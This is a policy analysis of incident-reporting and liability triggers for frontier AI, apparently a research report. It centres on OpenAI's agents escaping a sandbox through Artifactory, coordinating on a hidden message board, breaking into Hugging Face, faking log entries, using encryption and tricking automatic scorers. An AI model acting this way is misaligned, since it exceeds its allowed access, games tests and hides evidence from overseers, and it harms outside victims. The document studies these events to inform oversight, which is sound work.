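OpenAI and Hugging Face traced the breach to OpenAI's agents by comparing what each company had found. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account with another company. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the breach (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server.

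That is strong evidence, because each company had separately found the same account and credentials. But getting it required the victim to notice the attack and the developer to keep and check its records. Attribution would be much harder with a model that anyone can download and run, since the developer would have no transcripts of what the model did on other people's computers.

Investigators may also need to know which of a developer's models took part, because a law may cover one model but not another. Wijk and colleagues attributed about 95 percent of the agents in the attack to OpenAI's internal research model and about 5 percent to GPT-5.6 Sol. They could not rule out a small contribution from other models.

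### The METR and Redwood investigation

Two METR staff members and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits between July 29 and August 16. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this selection left gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set covering agents that had used the message board. They eventually reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

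They accepted no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the research model behind most of the attack.

OpenAI set the window for the investigation at 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. The window left out the first unauthorized message boards in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on July 19. The investigators also agreed not to examine:

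- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the security breach extended
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate
- how the behavior had arisen in training, or whether it was part of a wider pattern

Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI praised the report but told Mission Local that it hardly dealt with OpenAI's failures as an organization, including what the company knew and when. An official deciding whether to restrict OpenAI's work would probably want to start with those questions.

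OpenAI could also remove any nonpublic information from the report. The investigators stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so. They acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. This concern affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, and suggested requiring it by law for incidents above a set severity. Investigators would then not need an invitation, so they would not have to worry about future ones.

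#### What they found

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for the test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found the unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there between July 8 and 13. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. The faked log entries appeared in more than 7 percent of the transcripts, though all the cases the investigators found were small and easy to spot.

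The investigators' account differs from OpenAI's. OpenAI describes agents looking for the solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI also reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. That is hard to reconcile with false entries in 7 percent of the transcripts, though the two reports may describe different logs. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was not part of their assignment.

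Greenblatt (2026) adds, in a summary of the full report, that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They usually targeted the scorer, which is relevant to whether they deceived OpenAI in the sense California's law requires.

There was so much material that the investigators had to rely on AI to read the transcripts. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. It made errors that they did not catch for some time. In one case it summarized an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was deceptive. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies but were not confident that they would have noticed any. The main counts rest on large datasets and are probably about right, but the accounts of what individual agents were thinking deserve more caution.

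### How long detection took

The table gives the known dates for several cases from 2026. A dash means that no date or detail is confirmed.

| Case | Event | Developer found out | Disclosure | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 16, by Hugging Face; July 21, by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| German website taken over by OpenAI's agents | May | — | Early September, by Reuters | — |
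| Summaries altered by GPT-5.6 Sol | — | July 9 | September 16, by OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | — | September 10, to the Australian government | — |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | — | July 30, by Anthropic | — |
| Google's breach | — | — | — | — |

The dates for Anthropic come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), which reports that the breaches happened during misconfigured tests. In the weeks after the July intrusion, Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios.

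Hugging Face detected the break-in within five days of its start, while OpenAI took nine. For most of the other cases, the date on which the developer found out is missing. The Australian government heard about the Medicare event 84 days after it happened, but without the date of discovery, an outsider cannot tell how many of those days passed before the developer knew.

#### When the reporting clock starts

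Reporting deadlines limit only the time between discovering an incident and reporting it. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, California allows 15 days from discovery, and New York allows 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Neither law sets a deadline for discovery, so a company that took a year to find an incident could still report it on time.

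The total delay is the time a developer takes to detect an incident plus the time allowed for reporting it. If a developer takes 84 days to discover a reportable incident, California's deadline falls on day 99 and New York's on day 87, so New York's stricter law shortens the wait by only about 12 percent. If detection takes nine days, the deadlines fall on days 24 and 12, and New York's law halves the wait. Shorter deadlines therefore help most when developers detect events quickly.

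New York's "reasonable belief" wording does not address developers that never look for such events. Lawmakers could count the reporting deadline from the event instead, but a developer could then break the law before it had any chance to comply. To get events detected sooner, lawmakers would need to impose a separate duty to monitor.

California has two reporting routes that don't depend on the developer's monitoring. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the state, so a victim like Hugging Face doesn't have to wait for the developer to report it, although on July 16 Hugging Face could not have named a developer. SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. According to Gluck, the RAISE Act has no such protection.

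### Events that nobody finds

The number of events a developer reports depends on both how its models behave and how thoroughly it monitors them. Consider a hypothetical company that has 20 serious events in a year, monitors 90 percent of its agents' work, and catches 80 percent of the events in the work it monitors. It finds about 14 events. A second company has 40 events and an equally good monitor, but covers only 20 percent of its agents' work. It finds about 6, so it looks safer even though it had more events.

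After July, OpenAI searched the records of millions of past runs and found previously unidentified ways its models had been cheating on their training tasks. Other developers have probably missed events too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones more deeply, ideally using independent researchers.

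Outsiders could correct for under-counting if companies published the share of work they monitor and how often their monitors catch planted test events. In the example, dividing the first company's count of 14 by 0.9 and then by 0.8 gives about 19, close to the true number of 20. But this correction assumes that models behave similarly in monitored and unmonitored work. At OpenAI before July, the less closely watched work included hacking tests with reduced safeguards, where serious events were more likely than in ordinary coding.

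Companies also have an incentive to under-count if each event they find triggers a costly duty. Having to file a report of a few lines is unlikely to discourage them from looking for events, but a mandatory halt might.

### Verifying an event and verifying a forecast

Despite these problems, a logged event is easier to verify than a forecast of what a model could do. METR's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended on how METR counted cheating, whereas the July intrusion left matching records at two companies. An investigator with those records only needs to establish what happened, not infer from test tasks how a model would behave elsewhere.

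This advantage applies much more to what the agents did than to why they did it. OpenAI and the outside investigators both had the agents' written reasoning but still described the agents' aims differently. A trigger such as "entered another company's systems without permission" would therefore be easier to confirm than one that requires deception, because an official could check it against the access logs.

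This advantage also applies only to confirming that an event took place. Showing that none did is about as hard as showing that a model lacks an ability, because an empty log may mean that the agents behaved well, that nobody was monitoring them, or that they had turned the monitoring off. A regulator who receives a report of zero events would first need to know whether the company's monitoring could have caught one.

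## What does a trigger based on realized harm require?

A harm trigger depends less on the developer's own monitoring, because the people who suffer the harm usually notice it. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents. But before a duty begins, someone must still prove that the harm is of a kind the law lists and that a model caused or contributed to it, and investigators must work out whose model it was.

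### The harms on California's list

Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require harm, as the text in AGORA shows:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changes to or theft of them, resulting in death or bodily injury
- loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury
- harm resulting from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk"

One injury, even a minor one, is enough for the weights and loss-of-control categories. The catastrophe category, on its natural reading, requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer that lost control of a model would therefore have to report it if the model broke one person's wrist, but if the model injured no one and destroyed $900 million worth of equipment, no harm category would apply.

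SB 53 does not define "loss of control", and its definition of catastrophic risk covers only a "foreseeable and material" risk. After a disaster, a developer might argue that nobody could have foreseen what its model did, so no catastrophic risk had materialized. A court would probably ask only whether that general kind of disaster was foreseeable, and the definition already mentions cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade control. The wording is still awkward for a harm trigger, because surprising behavior is a large part of autonomy risk and the trigger becomes easier to dispute as the behavior becomes more surprising.

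### Serious incidents in the EU

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Property damage well below a billion dollars can therefore count under the Act.

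The Act doesn't specify a number of days for reporting, but the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice sets a deadline for each kind of harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report under the Code | Covered by SB 53's harm categories? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Only with injury or catastrophic damage |
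| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days | Only with injury or catastrophic damage |
| Death | 10 days | Yes, if it followed loss of control or unauthorized access to weights, or was part of a catastrophe |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Injury on the same conditions as death; property damage only above $1 billion |

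More serious harms do not always have shorter deadlines: a developer has twice as long to report a death as a break-in. A likely reason is that officials can still limit a spreading break-in or a power failure, while a faster report cannot help someone who has died.

The time to report starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough. The first report covers the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks and, within 60 days of resolving the incident, a final report that analyzes the causes. Under SB 53, a developer may add to its first report but doesn't have to. Under the Code, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies more willing to report before they know everything.

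The Code's list of harms includes cybersecurity breaches, but this entry works more like an observed-event trigger, because a break-in can be serious even if the intruders take nothing. The Act's own definition does not include breaches, and the Code is voluntary, so it is less certain that the Act requires a report on a break-in that does little damage.

The Act is also not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) notes. OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission about the German website its agents had taken over, a wiki for software developers, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). Researchers attributed 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages to 3,103 agents. But Euractiv reports that OpenAI filed no formal report about another security incident, known as RubyGems.

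The Commission has drafted more detailed guidance on a separate reporting duty, for "high-risk" AI systems. The draft's factors for property damage are how significant the property is and how permanent the damage is, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Its factors for environmental harm are the original condition of the environment and the extent, duration and reversibility of the damage, according to another firm, Freshfields. A similar list for break-ins could include how much data the intruders reached and how long the victim's services were down, which would leave developers less to dispute.

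### From the damage to the developer

Hugging Face can easily show that it suffered harm, since logs and staff records can document the intrusion and the cost of responding to it.

Although OpenAI had arguably lost control of its agents, the harm from the intrusion fits none of the three categories California lists. As Arnold and Llerena point out, there were no known injuries and the financial harm was limited.

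The intrusion fits the European list much better, because the Code includes cyberattacks. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on July 20, so the Code's five-day deadline would have fallen on July 25. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials said on July 31 that OpenAI had informed them before going public, so it met the deadline if that briefing counts as a report. It is less clear whether the Act applied at all. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks, and that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. Herbosch considers the July intrusion reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

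A larger attack would require deciding which losses count as damage. SB 53 counts "damage to, or loss of, property", whether tangible or intangible. But a company whose data an intruder has copied still has the data, and staff time spent on an investigation is not obviously lost property. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack cost each of 2,000 companies $600,000, half of it in staff time. The total is $1.2 billion, which is above the law's threshold, but without the staff time it is $600 million, which is well below it.

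#### Causation

For harm to count under SB 53, a model must "materially contribute" to a catastrophe. The law excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model's own contribution was not material. In the July attack, the models' contribution was clear. OpenAI had reduced its safeguards, and both companies' systems had weaknesses, but the agents found those weaknesses and carried out the attack with no human directing them.

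Causation is harder to show when the model contributes to harm through a person's actions. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). People can agree that the shooting happened but disagree about whether a report would have prevented it. This problem usually doesn't arise with an autonomous attack, because no human made the final decision.

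If several developers' agents take part in an attack, someone may also have to decide whether each developer's model made a material contribution. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the July attack, but nobody had to decide whether that was material because OpenAI also owned the main model. If another company had owned Sol, that company's duty to report a catastrophe could have depended on the answer.

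Evidence of causation can also disappear before anyone knows they will need it. The Code warns that information about an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer learns of the incident, so it expects developers to keep records beforehand. A harm trigger therefore works properly only if developers are required to keep logs before any harm occurs.

#### Responsibility

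Even when investigators trace an attack to a model, several companies may share responsibility. One may have trained the model, another may have built an agent with it, and a third may have given the agent too much access. SB 53 puts the reporting duty on the developer that trained the model. This rule is simple, but the developer may know less about the incident than the company running the agent.

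Who must pay is a separate question, and ordinary liability law offers several answers. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes three doctrines that do not require proof that the developer itself was careless:

- Product liability makes commercial sellers pay for injuries from foreseeable uses of a defective product.
- The doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities makes people pay for foreseeable harm from unusual, high-risk activities, even if they took reasonable care.
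- Employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, and courts could plausibly extend this rule to AI agents acting for their designers or users.

The employment rule would suit an incident like the one in July, because OpenAI both designed the agents and was using them. When the designer and the user are different companies, a court would have to hold one of them liable or divide the liability between them.

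### The case for waiting for harm

A capability threshold burdens the developers of every model that crosses it, including models that would never have hurt anyone. It also burdens customers when a useful product arrives late or not at all. A trigger based on realized harm places little burden on anyone until something has gone wrong, and by then nobody can dismiss the risk as hypothetical.

People also agree more easily on how much harm has occurred than on how dangerous a model is. METR's highest estimate of Sol's time horizon was more than 20 times its lowest. Two investigators with the same hospital records will differ far less on how many people were injured. Doctors, insurers and courts assess injuries and losses every day, while methods for testing whether a model could escape human control are only a few years old.

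The legal economist Steven Shavell pointed out another advantage of liability in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (2011): the state does not need to work out the expected harm from an activity if those who cause harm have to pay for it. A developer that expects to pay will look for the precautions that suit its own models, including ones no official has thought of.

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell considers a regulator that cannot observe how dangerous each company is and so sets one standard for all. The best single standard suits a company of average risk, so it makes safer companies spend too much on precautions and lets more dangerous ones spend too little.

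These are good arguments for making developers pay for harm, but much weaker ones for waiting for harm before requiring a report. Reporting is a small burden on developers, so avoiding unnecessary reports saves little. Arnold and Llerena object that if only mass damage or loss of life is reportable, the reports contain little that officials and the public don't already know. That objection is fair for SB 53's catastrophe category but less so for the injury categories, because officials might never hear about one injured person or might not realize that a model was involved.

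### Shavell's four conditions

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Shavell argues that whether liability works better than regulation depends on four conditions: who knows more about the risk, whether those responsible could pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

#### Who knows more about the risk

Liability works best when companies know more about the risk than the government does, because they can then better judge which precautions are worthwhile. AI developers know more about their own models because they have the transcripts, the internal test results and the unreleased models. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable" given how the company ran its tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).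 If he is right, OpenAI knew enough to prevent the attack, and no regulator did.

But a developer can know more than the government and still underestimate the danger. Shavell extends his model to cases where the regulator knows something about the risk that the companies do not, and shows that regulation can then correct for companies that take too little care. AI partly fits this case, because a public body that tests several developers' models, as the UK AI Security Institute does, can notice a problem the models share before any one developer does. This condition still favors liability, though less clearly than it would if developers understood their models well.

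#### Whether the developer could pay

A company has less reason to prevent harm that it could never pay for. In Shavell's model, a company spends an amount x on precautions, which reduces the probability p(x) of an accident that would do harm h. The best amount for society is the one that minimizes the total of precautions and expected harm:

x + p(x)h

A company facing liability minimizes something smaller:

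x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here q is the chance that the victims sue, y is the value of the company's assets, and min(h, y) is the smaller of h and y. The company ignores any harm beyond the value of its assets and discounts the rest by the chance that nobody sues.

Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of harm and has a 10 percent chance of happening if the developer takes no precautions. Suppose also that every $23 million spent on precautions cuts that chance to a tenth. The best amount to spend is then about $69 million, which leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident. A developer with $10 billion in assets and a 50 percent chance of facing a suit would spend only about $39 million, which leaves a chance of 1 in 500, or 20 times as high.

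The figures in existing rules suggest that this problem is real. The smallest property loss that SB 53 treats as catastrophic is about twice the annual revenue at which it counts a developer as large, and OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is far higher. Once harm exceeds a company's assets, the company has no additional financial reason to prevent greater harm. Compulsory insurance would help, but only up to the amount insurers were willing to cover.

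#### Whether the developer could escape a suit

Shavell writes that victims might not sue because they may be unable to trace the harm to its source, or because the harm may be spread thinly over many people. Both reasons apply to AI agents. Hugging Face could not identify its attacker without help, and the agents' use of encryption and faked log entries shows that AI agents, unlike a leaking chemical tank, can hide evidence of the harm they cause.

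Victims may have little reason to sue even when the agents are easy to trace. On the German wiki, the agents identified themselves as OpenAI's systems, but repairing one page costs almost nothing, so a lawsuit would probably cost the page's author more than the damage did.

New York's RAISE Act does not help such victims, because it gives private parties no right to sue under it, according to Morrison Foerster. A public official can sue when individuals don't, and California's case against OpenAI relies partly on the claim that the company has put the public at risk, according to the Associated Press. But if the state can act on risk alone, the trigger is no longer realized harm.

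#### What administration costs

Liability costs less to run than regulation because courts get involved only after an accident, while a regulator has to check everyone. That saving is large when a rule covers millions of drivers, but much smaller for frontier AI. The lead drafters of the Code's safety chapter assumed that its obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

Lawsuits over AI agents could also be expensive. The outside investigation of the July attack used $400,000 worth of AI access, and it did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, which would be central to a negligence claim. Administrative costs therefore give little reason to prefer either system.

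The conditions favor liability for an attack like the one in July, where both companies had records, the victim was easy to identify and the damage was limited. Regulation suits catastrophes better, because no developer could pay for the worst ones. Shavell similarly thought governments should directly constrain activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment.

He also found that combining liability with a required standard is generally better than using either alone. The standard can then be somewhat lower, because liability leads the more dangerous companies to do more than the minimum. But if companies are unlikely enough to be sued, or have few enough assets compared with the harm, liability adds nothing to the standard.

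### Harm that nobody can undo

Waiting for harm makes sense only if people can recover from it. The Code's list of features that can contribute to a systemic risk includes irreversibility, speed that outpaces any response, and the ability to set off further risks. A model that had copied itself onto thousands of computers might have all three. By the time it had caused enough damage to meet a harm trigger, it might be impossible to remove, even if the victims could be compensated.

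Supporters of harm triggers can reply that lesser harms usually come before greater ones. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times, and afterwards it strengthened its safeguards and isolated its tests more thoroughly. If most dangerous failures follow smaller ones, society can learn from the smaller failures without restricting every model that might be dangerous.

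This reply is reasonable, but it supports a much lower bar than California's. The July attack was the kind of lesser harm the reply relies on, and it fell into none of SB 53's three harm categories. A law that counted any damage to an outsider's computer systems would have covered it. Such a law would also produce reports of many ordinary faults, but officials could probably manage them if the law required only a short report.

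Lowering the harm threshold would not help with a model that behaved well until people could no longer stop it, because the model would cause no smaller harms beforehand. The July agents, however, misbehaved while OpenAI was still testing them.

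## How much warning does each trigger give?

A warning is useful only if people have enough time to act on it. Someone has to discover that a trigger has been met, decide what to do and finish doing it before the harm occurs. In symbols:

L > D + C + R

Here L is the lead time, D the detection lag, C the time people take to decide, and R the time their response takes to work. Six months of lead time is too little if the only adequate response takes a year, while two days may be plenty if someone can cut a network connection in an hour.

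OpenAI's response in July gives a rough idea of C and R. An alert reached its staff on July 19. The next day, according to OpenAI's technical report, they disabled the hacking test and blocked outbound network access from the research environment. By July 23 they had shut down work using the family of research models behind most of the attack, and on July 25 they stopped all training and use of the main model. OpenAI needed about one day for the most urgent steps and six for a full stop, while the whole company was responding to a known intrusion. It would probably have moved more slowly if the warning sign had not pointed to a victim.

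A trigger based on realized harm can protect only later victims. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. Three days later, on July 19, OpenAI's agents broke into OpenAI's own cloud systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios. OpenAI took four days to learn that the agents at Hugging Face were its own, too long to make use of the three days' warning.

### Warning signs before the break-in

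The first known sign came on May 8, during a training run. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. After reasoning for a long time about how to get the files, the agent tried to reach the internet by attacking Artifactory, the internal service that supplied software packages. The attempt failed.

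Within a week, agents were using Artifactory to leave each other notes. On May 13, an agent looking for a missing file searched Hugging Face's website and tried a publicly exposed access token. This agent was allowed to use the internet, but it chose the same target as the attackers in July and, like them, tried a credential that belonged to someone else.

By May 26, agents had found a flaw in Artifactory and used it to get onto the internet without permission. An internal team noticed around that time. On June 26, agents taking the hacking test gained administrator control of Artifactory. An alert came the next day, after which staff let the test continue.

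The agents kept using Artifactory so heavily that it went down on July 4. The outage led to another alert on July 5, and this time OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken over the service. The responders took it offline, removed a password that many agents shared, and blocked the flaws they had found. Hacking tests resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet through Artifactory again on July 8.

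The table assumes OpenAI would have noticed each sign immediately and then taken six days to stop the model, as it did after July 19.

| Date | Sign | Days before July 11 | Days left after a six-day response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 8 | An agent tries to reach the internet and fails | 64 | 58 |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet without permission | 46 | 40 |
| June 27 | An alert shows agents moving through the network | 14 | 8 |
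| July 5 | Responders find that agents control Artifactory | 6 | 0 |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again | 3 | Three days too late |

A full stop would have been in time if OpenAI had started it by June 27. Even on July 8, blocking outbound access within a day would probably have been enough.

OpenAI responded to the July 5 alert before the attack, which shows that enough time is necessary but not sufficient. Its staff repaired the flaws they knew about but did not deal with the agents' habit of looking for a way out and sharing what they found. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at the time or see why it mattered.

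People may have warned OpenAI earlier. Covino and colleagues mention media reports that someone had told the company its approach to training could lead to incidents like this one. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Mission Local that the company seemed to have carried on with "business as usual" despite the warning signs.

Some of that criticism benefits from hindsight. Anyone who knows how July ended can pick the relevant events out of two months of records, but the staff on call in June saw them among everything else the agents were doing. To judge how good these warnings were, we would also need to know how often similar behavior had led to no harm.

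### Do capability thresholds come first?

A duty begins when somebody establishes that its trigger has been met. The capability itself comes first, followed by observed events and then harm, since a model cannot break into a company before it is able to. But people can establish these facts in a different order, so a capability threshold may not give the earliest warning, though people often assume it does.

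| Trigger | Date in 2026 | Timing relative to July 11 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity | February 5 | 156 days before |
| OpenAI's agents begin trying to get around controls | May 8 | 64 days before |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | July 11 | Same day |
| OpenAI classes Astra as Critical in cybersecurity | September 1 | 52 days after |
| Anthropic declares its AI research threshold met | November 10 | 122 days after |

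The February finding fits the usual order. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first model OpenAI launched with a High rating in cybersecurity, which it gave as a precaution. The finding came early but was not very specific. By July, OpenAI had given all three GPT-5.6 models the same rating, so the rating could not show which model would cause trouble, or when.

OpenAI gave the Critical rating to a later model, after the July break-in, so anyone waiting for that rating before worrying about a break-in would have been too late. The rating does not establish that the July models were also Critical.

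A missed capability threshold can also delay the discovery of events. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not running its newer monitoring on the research model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. If a developer closely monitors only the models it considers dangerous, one wrong estimate can make it miss both warnings. A rule with both kinds of trigger therefore protects less than it appears to, unless the monitoring also covers models below the threshold.

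#### The AI research threshold

No developer is known to have declared an AI research threshold met before the July attack. Anthropic has since done so, in the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions of the document:

- On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until afterward.
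- On November 2, it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On November 10, it said that it had determined that the threshold was met.

The Romanian news report *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (Playtech.ro) describes the same change between the two November versions. Anyone who began preparing when Anthropic said "imminently" had eight days to do so.

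Anthropic based its determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had published a system card stating that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy applies when Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress.

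Counting expectations is a sensible way to get an earlier warning. A benchmark can show faster progress only after researchers have done the work that produced it, so a developer that waits for a clear trend will always be late. Anthropic may have been late anyway, since METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by July 15, 118 days before the declaration. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations lean toward thinking it had not.

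However, forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Anthropic's filing does not specify which future models it refers to, when Anthropic expects them or how much acceleration they will bring. According to Zinner, Anthropic also did not let METR publish some material, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic said that it was still "evaluating the implications" of the finding. Co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised on November 5 to publish a report on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat.

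It is hard to say how much warning this threshold gives. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, what she calls a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Progress could slow for many reasons, although The Indian Express reports that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks.

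The time needed to respond may not shrink to match. Anthropic warned in its November 2 filing that AI could speed up model development faster than the company could develop, test and introduce safety measures, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*. In the condition above, L would fall while R stayed the same. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, also describes each new model arriving sooner, which leaves people less time to check that it is safe before it helps build the next one.

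### Testing intervals and safety margins

Developers test their models at intervals, and a model can cross a threshold the day after a test. The capability threshold therefore has to be lower than the level at which the danger begins, by a margin that depends on how fast models are improving.

In June 2026, Anthropic said that the length of task models could complete on their own was doubling every four months, according to LB.ua's *Anthropic закликав скоординовано сповільнити розвиток ШІ через ризики його самовдосконалення* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. At that rate, over t months the length grows by a factor of:

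2<sup>t/4</sup>

This is about 1.7 in three months and 2.8 in six.

Suppose, for illustration, that the danger begins at a time horizon of 40 hours. If testers check every three months, a model that was just under the threshold at one test could have a time horizon 1.7 times as long by the next. The threshold must therefore be no higher than 40/1.7, or about 24 hours, to catch the model by 40 hours. The developer also needs time to decide and respond after the test, and the model's abilities may keep growing in the meantime.

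| Months between tests | Months to decide and respond | Growth before safeguards are ready | Highest threshold that leaves enough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.7 times | 24 hours |
| 6 | 0 | 2.8 times | 14 hours |
| 3 | 2 | 2.4 times | 17 hours |
| 6 | 2 | 4 times | 10 hours |

The threshold also needs a margin for measurement error. METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, but the upper end of its confidence interval was 40 hours, about 3.5 times as high. Allowing for an error that large would lower the 17-hour threshold to about 5 hours, and Sol's estimate is already more than twice that. A threshold with enough margin for every source of delay and error would probably cover almost every new frontier model, so it would hardly help anyone decide which ones to worry about.

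In this example, more accurate tests would help more than more frequent ones. If there were no measurement error, testing every three months instead of every six would allow the threshold to rise from 10 hours to 17. With testing every three months, eliminating measurement error would allow it to rise from 5 hours to 17.

The calculation also assumes that the doubling time stays the same. If it fell to two months, abilities would grow by a factor of 2.8 in three months, so testing every three months would leave as large a gap as testing every six months does now. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which makes this a practical concern, though METR measured progress on a different scale.

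Developers can also produce new models faster than a fixed schedule tests them. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. If tests took place every three months, a model could help build its successor before being tested. Outside reviews take even longer. METR published its view of Anthropic's July 15 models on November 5, 113 days later. If task length doubles every four months, it would have grown by a factor of about 1.9 in that time. Testing each model before staff start using it would close much of this gap, although a model's abilities can also grow during training.

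### How much a warning sign shows

An event that comes early is less useful if it happens just as often in harmless models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 percent of frontier models will cause serious harm unless someone steps in. Let p be this starting probability, and let r be how many times likelier a given event is in the dangerous models than in the harmless ones. After people see the event, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model is dangerous as:

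rp / (rp + 1 − p)

If an event is ten times as likely in dangerous models as in safe ones, observing it raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 1 percent to about 9 percent. If it is only twice as likely, the probability rises to about 2 percent. Most warnings are false in both cases, even though the first kind of event is strong evidence by most standards.

Imagine 1,000 models, of which 10 are dangerous, and an event that occurs in half of the dangerous ones.

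| How much likelier the event is in dangerous models | Dangerous models with the event | Harmless models with the event | Share of warnings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5 | About 50 | 91% |
| Twice | 5 | About 248 | 98% |

Both events identify the same number of dangerous models, but the weaker one produces about five times as many false alarms. A rule that stopped work after every alarm would stop 10 harmless models for each dangerous one if it used the stronger event, and about 50 if it used the weaker one.

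The same calculation works for capability thresholds. A model must be capable of a certain kind of harm before it causes it, so a well-placed threshold should catch all 10 dangerous models, while the event caught only 5. But if half of the harmless models also cross the threshold, it produces 495 false alarms, far more than the event did. As more models cross the threshold, crossing it becomes weaker evidence that any one of them is dangerous.

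Nobody knows the real ratio for any of the events at OpenAI. OpenAI's technical report describes reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by unintended means, as a common problem in training and testing. If nearly every model tries shortcuts, a failed attempt like the one on May 8 is weak evidence of danger. Escaping the sandbox and reaching the internet is probably rarer, so the events of May 26 should have counted for more.

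Repeated signs can add up quickly if they are independent. Two independent signs, each ten times more likely in dangerous models, would raise the probability that a model is dangerous from 1 percent to about 50 percent. The signs at OpenAI were not independent, because most of them involved the same package service and agents were passing on what they had learned. OpenAI learned less from seeing the problem again in June than it would have from an unrelated failure, although the repeat did show that nobody had fixed the problem.

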